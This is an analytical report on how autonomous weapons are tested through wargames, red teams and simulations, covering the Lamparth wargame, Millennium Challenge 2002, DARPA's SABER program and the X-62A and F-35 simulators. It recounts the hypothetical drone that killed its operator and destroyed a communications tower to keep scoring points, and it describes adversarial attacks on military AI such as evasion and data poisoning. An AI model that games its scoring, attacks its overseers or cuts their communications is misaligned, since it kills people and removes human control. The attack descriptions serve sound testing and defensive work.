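The script had all 48 teams face the misfire, including those with the more accurate weapon, so the experiment cannot show how often the weapon would fail. It was designed to measure how people choose. China's posture affected the teams' choices, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect.

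With 48 teams, the study could reliably detect only a large effect of accuracy. If the teams split evenly, 24 had each level of accuracy. If half the teams in one group chose automatic fire, the share in the other group would have to differ by about 1.96 × √(0.25/24 + 0.25/24), or 28 percentage points, to be significant on a standard test. Accuracy could therefore have changed the decisions of one team in five without producing a significant difference. In an earlier version of the study, with 107 players in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues saw a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it wasn't significant. With more than twice as many teams, they reported no effect.

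The accuracy figures should have mattered to the players, because a system assessing 300 boats would get 45 to 90 of them wrong at the lower accuracy and 3 to 15 at the higher. But the briefing did not say whether a wrong assessment meant ignoring an attacker or firing on a fisherman, which might explain why some teams gave the figures little weight. If real officials also give such figures little weight, better test data alone will not make them more careful about what they delegate. Only a study of people could show whether officials respond this way.

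Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether teams behaved consistently. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 per cent chance of choosing them in the second, compared with 65 per cent for teams that chose de-escalatory ones. These numbers depend on a classification that the researchers call subjective. It counts keeping both targeting and firing under human control as aggressive, presumably because people could still open fire.

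### Language models as players

Experts are expensive and hard to gather, so the researchers also gave the game to three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each setup, a model simulated 80 games, writing the discussion among six imaginary players and then choosing the team's actions. The newer models were more capable in general but matched the experts less closely. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

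The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. This is a serious flaw in a substitute for human players, because a sponsor might want to know whether a cautious admiral would overrule an eager one.

Today's models are far more capable than these three, so the scores are little guide to how well a current model would do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models through simulated nuclear crises and argues that they can play thousands of games, producing data that would otherwise take decades of history or impossibly expensive experiments. *When the World's at Stake*, published in War on the Rocks, replies that the results show how language models behave in games but are little guide to crises between people. This objection seems right if the models are meant to stand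 in for people. To answer it, researchers would have to compare the models' play with that of human experts, as Lamparth and colleagues did, and repeat the comparison for each new model.

The objection is weaker if armed forces use the same model to advise commanders. The model in the game is then a component of the real system, and a bad recommendation is an actual failure of that component, even though the briefing is fictional.

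Other recent exercises have dealt with crises broader than the failure of a single weapon. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, for example, describes a series of exercises called "Robot Insurgency", set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most kinds of work.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test of a drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. In this account, the software earned points for destroying sites, and when the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications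 tower that carried the operator's orders.

In early June, news outlets around the world repeated the story as the result of an Air Force test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He maintained that the outcome was plausible.

The word "simulation" probably helped the story spread. Most readers picture software running on a computer, but the UK handbook counts even role-playing as simulation. An officer can truthfully say that his team simulated an attack when six people only talked about one. A reporter could have found out what happened by asking which software flew the drone, how many times it ran and who kept the logs, because a thought experiment involves no software, runs or logs.

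The drone behaves as it does because whoever invented the story gave its software points for destroying sites, no penalty for killing its operator and the freedom to attack anything. In a wargame, a person also decides how the weapon behaves. The story may be useful as a hypothesis, because software trained by trial and error does exploit badly written scoring rules, and engineers could test a particular drone for this. But it is not evidence that any existing drone would attack its operator.

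Published games can be misread in the same way. The headline "AI weapon misfires in war game, killing Chinese fishermen" would accurately describe the study by Lamparth and colleagues, but it would leave most readers with a false belief.

### Repeating the game

The UK handbook says that wargames are not reproducible. Different players make different choices in the same situation, and the same players may choose differently on another day. The handbook warns of "false lessons" from a single run and says that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. War on the Rocks notes that wargaming normally relies on small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences. It adds that games give players an unrealistic bias towards action. Few players want to spend a day-long game waiting, and this bias is a particular problem for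 studies of escalation.

Experimental wargamers borrow methods from clinical trials. They keep the scenario fixed, randomly assign teams to versions that differ in one respect, and record every team's choices in the same form. With enough teams, the differences between players tend to average out. The game by Lamparth and colleagues works this way, but to keep the scenario fixed, it gives every team the misfire regardless of what the team recommended. Players therefore respond to the consequences of the president's decision instead of their own, which leaves out part of NATO's definition of a wargame.

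Other designers repeat a freer game while varying its assumptions. For *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most scenarios the invasion failed, but the defenders suffered heavy losses. A later version with nuclear weapons, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), was played 15 times with different Chinese nuclear postures and limits on US strikes against mainland China. A result that holds across most of these changes is less likely to depend on one team or one assumption.

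But repetition cannot correct an error that all the runs share. In the early 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND designed separate games about nuclear war. The mathematicians' games led quickly to nuclear strikes, while the social scientists' games produced restraint. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery (2021) attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' games, which engaged the players' emotions. Playing each game a hundred more times would have made both results more precise without showing which was closer to reality. Likewise, a thousand plays with the imaginary navy drone would only bring its observed error rate closer to the 5 per cent set by the designer.

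Repeated play can still help testers if the designer varies the drone's error rate. Some teams could play with a drone that wrongly attacks 1 per cent of fishing boats, and others with one that wrongly attacks 5 or 20 per cent. NATO says that wargames are usually more valuable early in an analysis and are not "validation tools by themselves". An early game could help engineers plan a later trial. If commanders leave the drone on automatic at 1 and 5 per cent but take back control at 20, the engineers will need a trial large enough to tell 5 per cent from 20.

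## Red teams that try to make the weapon fail

A red team with access to a real autonomous weapon can find failures that nobody knew about, whereas a wargame includes only the failures that someone has written into its rules. However, armed forces use the term "red team" for several activities, and most of them are done without access to the weapon.

Some red teams challenge plans. Their members, staff officers or outside analysts, work from documents and interviews and produce a written critique or a briefing. If a navy plans to send autonomous drones through a busy strait, the red team might ask what happens when the enemy hides among the fishing boats. It can show that the planners overlooked this possibility but not what the drones would do.

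An opposing force plays the enemy in an exercise. Its officers command real troops, simulated units or both, and usually know only what a real enemy could find out. The resulting record of moves and losses can show how a weapon and its crew cope with an opponent who is trying to win.

Technical red teams are engineers and hackers who attack the weapon's sensors, data or software. They may have a full copy of the software or only be able to watch the weapon from a distance. They produce a list of attacks that worked, ideally with logs that let other engineers repeat them.

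### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about how freely an opposing force may act comes from Millennium Challenge, an exercise that did not test an autonomous weapon. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 with more than 13,500 military personnel, combining live forces with computer simulation. The $250 million exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly, in a conflict set in 2007.

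Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the force opposing the US side, Blue. He played a rogue general in a Persian Gulf country. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained secret for 22 years. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a researcher requested it in 2013, and five agencies reviewed it before the Pentagon released a redacted version.

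Filters on Van Riper's computer hid Blue's true positions. He sent sensitive orders by courier because Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls. On 26 July, the day before Blue's ultimatum expired, Red rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. Van Riper then struck first, with missiles and aircraft. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the simulated attack sank 19 US ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

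The organisers paused the game and "refloated" most of the fleet. They counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had based this number on the minimum Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had judged the losses to be much heavier. The organisers later found that a fault in the simulation had stopped some Blue missiles from shooting down missiles launched by Red aircraft. When the officer discounted every hit by an air-launched missile, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*.

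Van Riper also objected to restrictions on what Red could do. Before play began, the organisers let Blue's ships sail into the Gulf without allowing Red to lay mines or attack them on the way. Red could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue did not have enough staff to play around the clock. A revision of the night rules on 29 July let Blue, but not Red, start fights on land.

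On the same day, the exercise director began sending orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Some of Red's surviving air-defence units had to switch on their radars so that Blue could strike them. If that failed, the organisers planned to turn the units off in the simulation. The director also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. On 5 August, when Blue could not gather enough forces to take four islands, the organisers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find Red's commander, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

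Van Riper considered the result "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, because Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy. He thought Millennium Challenge could be presented only as a training exercise.

General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, replied at a press briefing that September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's position, but that Van Riper had viewed an experiment as an exercise. Real troops were going to land from real transport aircraft, which were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a commander at war would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither. He denied that the organisers had fixed the outcome, though he regretted having promised "free play".

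Kernan also had an explanation for the loss of the fleet. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts there too. Blue's fleet therefore sat just offshore, when the navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they attacked commercial traffic as soon as they came on. The simulation's designers had built it for battles on the open sea, without civilians nearby.

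Kernan said real defences would not attack commercial traffic, and the fault may well have been confined to the simulation. In a test of an autonomous weapon, however, such a fault would be one of the most important events of the day. Before anyone switched off the simulated version, engineers would need to find out whether the real software could make the same mistake.

### What free play can show

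The organisers had good reasons to refloat the fleet. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, told Jones that the organisers had to do whatever such a complicated event required. About a fifth of the forces were taking part in live exercises, which could not have continued realistically without the ships.

Red's attack showed that a coordinated strike could overwhelm a fleet close to shore with some of its defences switched off, but not how the same fleet would have done over the horizon with its defences on. The recount that saved the *Antietam* does not answer that question, because it corrected only one of the simulation's faults.

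After 29 July, Joint Forces Command could not learn whether its concept would defeat an enemy who fought back, but it could still learn whether its staff could plan a landing while aboard an aircraft in flight. Kernan considered that planning a success. Some of Blue's apparent successes were also doubtful. Its ships fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than they could have had in 2007, and Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from how well that defence worked.

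Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that an autonomous weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries". If the opposing force in a trial must park its vehicles in the open at ten o'clock because the test range is booked until noon, the weapon might hit every target, but testers would still learn almost nothing about how it performs against an adaptive enemy. Kernan preferred to run more such experiments in simulation, where staff can reset and repeat the battle without wasting the troops' time. Testers could let the enemy play freely there and use a scripted live trial to check the equipment. A report that combined the results would need to identify which event each came from. Van Riper's report is a good model for this because he listed each restriction and judged how much it had harmed the assessment.

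### Marines against a robot

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre tells a story about a robot that was supposed to detect people approaching a squad. The robot was part of a program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology. Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

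Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, Root challenged them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. All eight Marines who tried succeeded. They moved in unusual ways or hid behind ordinary objects, and the software had learned to recognise little except people walking.

This is an anecdote about one prototype on one day, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. It still illustrates why testers need people who are free to behave oddly. A larger test with Marines walking normally might have produced an excellent score and missed the problem.

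The Marines had advantages that an enemy might lack. They had spent nearly a week with the system, they knew where it was, and nobody was shooting at them. They also had to cause only one kind of failure, a missed detection, which in a weapon would have let the enemy escape. Their success does not show that they could have tricked a weapon into attacking a bystander.

### What DoD tells testers to attack

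The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires live-fire testing to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train or test the AI. Interrogation means sending the system queries to learn about it. Evasion means deceiving the system so that it gives a wrong result, as the Marines did. The manual defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI, which is so general that it hardly describes an attack. Security researchers usually use the word for copying a model or recovering its training data.

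Test organisations are also supposed to seek contracts that give them access to the trained model, its training data and the developer's methods, which is more than most enemies would have at first. But the manual doesn't specify how skilled the attackers should be or how long they should try. DoD's general rules for live-fire testing also apply, but a short attempt by an inexperienced team would seem to satisfy the wording of this manual.

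For developmental testing, the Department of Defense provides guidance but no requirements. Its 2025 guidebook recommends repeating attacks as engineers learn more about the weapon, varying the methods, and checking each layer of the weapon's defences. It also recommends simulated enemies controlled by AI, which could try far more attacks than a human team, although people still have to decide the simulated enemy's capabilities and goals. The guidebook warns that assumptions about an adversary "may not fully represent real-world threats".

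The guidebook also recommends that red teams keep attacking weapons after fielding, because complete testing is often impossible beforehand and many of the most serious failures are rare. By then, the team can copy methods that real enemies have started to use. But troops may already be relying on the weapon when the team finds a serious fault.

### SABER

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program aims to build a red team for military AI. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can manipulate an AI system by controlling its input, but they have usually tested such attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the program exists because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks therefore "remain largely unknown".

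SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming has been "overly focused on the model". An attacker could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. A drone's image recogniser might resist every altered picture in a laboratory and still fail because someone has tampered with the video reaching it. Bastian adds that industry has concentrated on language models and other generative AI, while many battlefield systems use older kinds of machine learning.

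The program is due to last about two years. After four months of planning, the team spends nine months on four exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeats the process with drones. DOT&E is one of the partners.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the planned exercises, which last at least seven days and give the red team different amounts of information so that researchers can compare the results. With "white-box" access, attackers can normally inspect the whole model. With "gray-box" access they know part of it, and with "black-box" access they can only give it inputs and see the outputs. DARPA also plans to test "hidden-box" access, which appears to mean that attackers can neither inspect the model nor query it directly.

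The team's score depends on how far it degrades both the system and the decisions of the person supervising it. Measuring both is sensible because an attack that fools the software may achieve little if the supervisor notices. DARPA will also count the computing resources the team uses, so an attack that needs a data centre should look less practical than one that needs a laptop.

SABER's results will apply only partly to autonomous weapons. Bastian gives carrying supplies and evacuating casualties as examples of what the vehicles might do. A vehicle that mistakes a bush for a boulder may stop, whereas a weapon that makes a similar mistake may fire. DARPA also told applicants to assume that the systems operate independently, without swarming, so attacks on cooperation between drones may receive little attention.

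DARPA's public description of SABER contains no success rates. The exercises require secret clearances, and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. This secrecy is reasonable because a list of working attacks would help an enemy, but it also means that outsiders may hear that a system "passed" without learning how much access the attackers had.

### When an attack works

One successful attack shows that a failure is possible, unless the testers created the weakness themselves, as the organisers of Millennium Challenge did by placing the fleet near the shore.

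A red team's success rate doesn't show how often an enemy would succeed. Suppose a red team can place a decoy exactly where it wants and fools a drone in nine out of ten attempts. An enemy would also have to learn about the drone, predict its route and put the decoy there in time. If the enemy managed all that on one flight in 20, the attack would defeat 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent, of flights.

That 4.5 per cent figure would soon rise, because an enemy who saw the decoy work would build more and put them on every likely route. If decoys then covered half the flights, they would defeat 45 per cent of all flights, although the drone had not changed. Testers can measure how well a method works once it is in place and what it costs the attacker, but the enemy decides how often to use it.

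### When an attack fails

If a red team finds no weaknesses, that is some evidence that the weapon is reliable, but usually not much. Suppose a weapon has one serious weakness and the team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it each day. The chance that the team misses it throughout a seven-day exercise is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. An enemy with the same skill and access who tried for 60 days would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of missing it.

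If officials thought beforehand that there was an even chance of such a weakness, they should lower their estimate to 0.48 / (0.48 + 1), or about 32 per cent, after the team fails to find one. That is still far from proof of safety. The calculation also overstates how much the result should reassure them, because it treats each day as an independent chance to find the weakness, and a team that starts with the wrong idea may spend the whole week on it.

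A red team's access to a system can matter more than the time it has. A team with a full copy of the software might find an attack in two days, while one that can only watch the drone overhead finds none in a week. Drones crash, and an enemy who recovers one can study it at leisure, so officials who treat the second result as the realistic one may underestimate the risk. SABER's comparison of access levels could therefore be more useful than a single verdict, because it would show how much a system depends on the enemy not knowing how it works.

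The rules for the attackers can also determine the result. Range officials may forbid jamming near an airport, or a program manager may refuse to risk the only prototype. DARPA restricts SABER's team to effects on the AI parts of the system. The team can use hacking or electronic warfare to reach the AI, but it gets no credit for attacking a command post. SABER's limits are reasonable for a program about AI, but an enemy would not follow them. A finding that "the red team could not stop the vehicle" would be misleading unless the report also listed the limits.

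### Adding systematic tests

Red teams are good at finding unexpected failures, but they often leave parts of a weapon untested. A clever team may spend all week on the camera because its members know cameras, and never look at the radar. Test organisations can compensate by also using methods that check possible failures systematically.

The Department of Defense's manual lists several methods for finding failures. In fuzz testing, a program generates large numbers of random and unexpected inputs. In combinatorial testing, testers choose trials to cover interactions among conditions. Suppose ten conditions, such as light, distance and speed, each have three settings. There are 59,049 possible combinations, but 15 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. Those trials would reveal a fault that always occurs when fog and low speed are present together. They could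 miss one that also requires a particular sun angle, and they would not reveal a trick that depends on something outside the ten conditions.

Engineers can also look for failures on paper. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which experts map who or what controls each part of a system. For every command, they ask what would happen if it:

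- did not come
- came when it should not
- came too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped too soon or lasted too long

A team applied this analysis to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One issue was that it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the software. The analysis doesn't produce probabilities, and its quality depends on the experts who do it. But it led them to examine commands that a red team looking for a quick success might have ignored.

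The two approaches work best when each guides the other. If a red team finds that a drone overlooks a partly hidden vehicle, testers can vary the distance, light and amount of cover to find the conditions in which it fails. Engineers may then retrain the software on these examples. Repeating the original trick would be a weak test of the repair, because the software may have learned to handle little more than that trick. The red team should also attack the new version, with enough time to try something different.

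## Computer simulations of autonomous weapons

Testers don't have enough drones or range time to try a drone at every distance, in every light and against every kind of cover. They therefore do most of this work in constructive simulations, where a computer simulates the weapon, its crew and the enemy.

### How a simulated attack works

Suppose engineers use a simulation to predict what a drone will do when it hunts for a missile launcher on a road that buses also use. A terrain model contains the road, hills and trees, and calculates what blocks the drone's view. A sensor model estimates what the camera would detect at a given distance and in given weather. A behaviour model determines the drone's next action, and other models move the launcher and the buses.

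The computer advances the scene in small steps, perhaps a tenth of a second each. At every step it moves the vehicles, updates the camera's view and applies the drone's latest decision. When a result depends on chance, such as whether the camera detects a bus behind a tree, the computer draws a random number. Engineers repeat the attack with new random numbers to obtain a distribution of outcomes, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

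In 10,000 runs, a simulated drone might hit its target, a launcher, 8,600 times, attack nothing 1,250 times and hit a bus 150 times. If the computer saved the random numbers, engineers can replay any of those 150 runs with only one change, such as removing a tree. If the drone then no longer hits the bus in 140 of them, the tree was probably the main cause. Investigators of a real accident can almost never rerun the event this way. However, the replays explain only the simulated drone's failure, and the real drone may fail for other reasons or not at all.

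The Department of Defense allows simulation to complement live data in operational tests of autonomous weapons. It also requires test organisations to link live systems with simulated ones to explore failures safely. In some live trials, for example, crews fire real missiles at simulated targets. The test strategy must cover the use of simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", which are the hardest to stage on a range.

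### Stand-in models and real software

The behaviour model may be only a stand-in for the weapon's software, such as a short list of rules under which the simulated drone attacks anything with a match score above 0.9. Stand-ins run fast, and engineers can use them before the real software exists, for example to work out how far a drone's sensors need to reach. But a stand-in, like a die roll in a wargame, produces only the errors that somebody wrote into it, so it cannot reveal a coding error in the real drone's software.

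Engineers can run the weapon's actual software in the simulation, which the Department of Defense recommends "when practical" in its guidebook on developmental testing. This lets them find faults they did not know about, such as a drone resuming a cancelled attack after its radio link returns. Results about target recognition are less reliable because they still depend on how realistic the simulated images are.

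Testers may not be able to get the software, because the developer often owns it. The guidebook warns that they may have to negotiate access in the contract. It also recommends government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. Even an honest company that builds both the drone and the simulator could make the same wrong assumption in each.

### Automated searches for failure

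Most random runs take place in ordinary conditions and end without a failure. To find failures faster, engineers let software choose the conditions. Automatic domain randomisation, which developers also use to train machine-learning systems, varies the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain. It also varies the weapon itself, for example by adding noise to its sensors. Testers still have to set realistic ranges, because they will not learn how ice affects the camera if the simulated temperature never falls below freezing.

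Boundary testing focuses on conditions where a small change greatly affects the result. Suppose a drone recognises a bus when visibility is 2,000 metres but not when it is 400 metres. The software tries 1,200 metres, then the midpoint between the closest known success and failure, and so on. After six tries, it has narrowed the boundary to a 25-metre range (1,600 / 2⁶). Testing at every 25-metre step would take about 60 tries. If chance affects the result, each try needs many runs, so the method avoids even more of them. However, it can mislead if there is more than one boundary. If the drone also fails at around 1,500 metres because of glare, the search might miss that failure.

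Testers can use these boundaries to plan live trials. If the simulated drone begins to miss buses when visibility falls to 800 metres, a few real flights in similar haze will probably teach them more than many flights on a clear day. Engineers can also save every failure and rerun it after each software change. This practice, called regression testing, catches faults that a repair introduces elsewhere. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one version of the fighter's software in fiscal 2025, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing.

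An automated search also readily finds faults in the simulator. It may return hundreds of attacks on buses that were caused by the simulated buses sinking halfway into the road, so engineers must check each kind of failure before attributing it to the weapon. The share of runs that fail, like a red team's tally, is not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

### Two sensors in fog

Some errors in a simulator make the weapon look safer than it is, and an automated search will not expose them. Suppose a drone carries a camera and an infrared sensor, and calls off its attack if either one detects a bus near the target. Each sensor misses 5 per cent of buses in clear air and 50 per cent in fog. If a fifth of missions take place in fog, each sensor misses 14 per cent of buses overall (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50).

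The simulator's designer knows only the 14 per cent figure and has the computer draw a separate random number for each sensor. This treats the sensors' errors as independent, but fog degrades both at once.

| Case | Chance that both sensors miss the bus |
|---|---|
| Simulator, with independent errors | 0.14 × 0.14 = 1.96% |
| Real missions in clear air | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Real missions in fog | 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% |
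| All real missions | 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.2% |

The real drone would overlook a bus 5.2 per cent of the time, more than two and a half times as often as the simulated one. More simulation runs would not correct this error. After 10,000 runs, the engineers would typically report a joint miss rate of 1.96 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.7 to 2.2. A million runs would narrow the interval to between 1.93 and 1.99, still well below the true rate.

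Testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the mistake either, because each does miss 14 per cent of buses. The engineers need live trials with both sensors running in a realistic mix of weather. In 400 such trials they should expect about 21 double misses, compared with the 8 the simulator predicts. But if the range closes in fog, they should expect only one double miss, and the simulator will seem too pessimistic.

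The designer can correct the simulator by having it choose the weather first and then use the miss rates for that weather. The 5.2 per cent figure still assumes that the sensors fail independently within the fog. If the same dense patches always hide a bus from both sensors, the joint miss rate in fog is 50 per cent and the overall rate is 10.2 per cent.

### Validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), usually cited as Instruction 5000.61, defines three terms for checking a simulator. Verification establishes whether the simulator matches its designer's description. Validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is acceptable for that use.

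The fog simulator would pass verification, because its designer intended the errors to be independent. Validators might also find it good enough for comparing search routes on clear days, but its estimates of the danger to buses would be badly wrong. Readers therefore learn little when a developer calls a simulator "validated" without naming the use.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.102, contains its detailed rules for operational and live-fire testing. The organisation that will accredit the simulator has to set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept, so that it can't look at the results first and then decide that they were close enough. Validators compare simulated results with live data from matching conditions. They are not allowed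 to use data that went into building the simulator, since a model adjusted to fit ten flights will probably match those ten even if it predicts the eleventh badly.

The manual also requires estimates of two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as samples accumulate. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant, unknown error, like the one in the fog example, and is "independent of the number of samples". An unknown error is hard to estimate, but one way is to vary the doubtful assumption, for instance by running the simulator with independent errors and again with fully shared ones. That would have given the engineers a range wide enough to include the truth, but only if somebody had doubted the assumption.

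For programs under DOT&E's oversight, a simulator must be accredited before the simulated trials that count, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. Where live data are missing, testers may sometimes extrapolate from physical laws or rely on expert review, but they must explain the limits, and the gap may still prevent accreditation. Testers most want simulation for situations they can't stage, such as a swarm attack through heavy jamming, but they have the least live data for those situations. The manual suggests validating each part of a simulator separately and also validating the connections between parts, which is where the fault occurred in the fog example.

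A simulation's model of the enemy is harder to validate than its model of the weather. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. Its analysts may know a good deal about an existing jammer, but they can only guess at the one that an enemy will build after studying the weapon. Methods borrowed from civilian industry share this problem. Pedestrians, for example, rarely try to make a self-driving car misidentify them. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) want armed forces to adopt simulation-based testing and other engineering methods proven in fields such as car manufacturing, but acknowledge that these still need validation under adversarial conditions.

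### The limits that DoD concedes

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends simulation but warns against relying on it too much. It uses the term "reality gap" for the mismatch that arises when a simulated environment leaves out real uncertainties and interactions. For example, a drone may fly perfectly in simulation because the simulation omits wind gusts between buildings.

The gap between simulation and reality is a particular concern when a weapon's software has learned by trial and error in a simulator. Such software can depend on the simulator's errors, for instance by making turns that would stall a real aircraft. Testers who use the same simulator will then see excellent results. A second simulator built by different people, or a real flight, may reveal the problem.

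Speed also limits simulation, because some autonomous software runs properly only in real time. Its designers tuned it to the rate at which the weapon's sensors deliver data. If the simulated world runs ten times faster and the software cannot keep up, the simulated drone will act on old information and perform worse than the real one would. At normal speed, 10,000 attacks of ten minutes each would take one computer about 69 days. A hundred computers could finish in about 17 hours, but if the software needs the drone's own hardware, the test team needs a hundred sets of it.

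Fidelity, or closeness to reality, also requires money and computing time. Complex terrain and large numbers of interacting vehicles slow a simulation down, and modelling them requires collecting data. Two common game engines, Unity and Unreal, handle rotation differently, which complicates connecting simulators built on them. The guidebook advises engineers to start with simple models and add detail where it affects the answer. For example, leaves on trees hardly matter in a study of whether two drones will collide, but they may determine whether a drone recognises a parked truck.

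### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program is an early example of software moving from simulation to a real aircraft. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight competition, AI agents flew simulated F-16s against each other. In December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and flew it several times over a few days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) concluded from those flights that AI agents could control a full-scale fighter.

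The team made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month, the X-62A flew its first dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, it came within 2,000 feet of the F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour, with two pilots aboard for safety.

Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose team used the same aircraft, said flying the agents was critical to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours because a separate safety system on the X-62A removed the need to recheck the aircraft's airworthiness each time.

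The number of changed lines is a poor measure of the reality gap, because it does not separate corrections from new features. But with so much changing between flights, the team was testing a series of versions, and the last one may have flown only once or twice. Twenty-one flights without a crash are therefore weaker evidence that the final version is reliable than 21 such flights of that version would have been. The dogfights also tested how the AI flew against a known opponent, not whether it could tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

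The work has since moved beyond a single experimental aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, converted under the VENOM program, while a person supervised. The following month, D'Urso (2026) reported that AI agents had made 27 intercepts over eight X-62 flights, using data from an infrared search pod. Calculating a success rate from these intercepts would require the number of attempts. A real sensor exposes the software to errors that engineers would have to anticipate and model in a simulation.

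### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment is one of the best-documented examples of how long it can take to make a simulator good enough for operational testing. The F-35 is a crewed fighter, not an autonomous weapon, and the environment is a virtual simulator in which real pilots sit in cockpits.

The F-35's operational test began in 2018, and pilots completed the open-air part in June 2021. They still had to fly 64 trials in the simulator, because the test ranges lacked some of the modern air defences the F-35 might face. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 11 trials of defence against aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles and 31 of combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The 64 trials made up 42 per cent of all mission scenarios in the test, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap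 In Simulation Capability*.

The F-35 trials were delayed for more than two years because the simulator was not ready. A year before they took place, DOT&E warned that new deficiencies and delays in validation could push back even the latest schedule. The F-35's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, when it still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in its models of the aircraft, the battlefield and the enemy. The trials took less than a month. Pilots finished the last one on 21 September, Military Times (2023) reported.

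The number of deficiencies, sixty-five, does not by itself show how far to trust the results, because an error in a cockpit display might be harmless while an error in the range of an enemy missile could distort every battle. DOT&E examined the workarounds and judged that the testing would be adequate. Its acting head wrote in the *Director's Introduction* to a later annual report that the simulator had allowed scenarios with more enemy defences than open-air testing could provide. DOT&E had championed the simulator, so it was not entirely impartial, but open-air ranges offered no good alternative.

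The delay held up the test report and the formal decision on full-rate production, which came in March 2024. Manufacturers kept building the aircraft in the meantime, and had built 628 F-35s for the US services by the time the trials ended.

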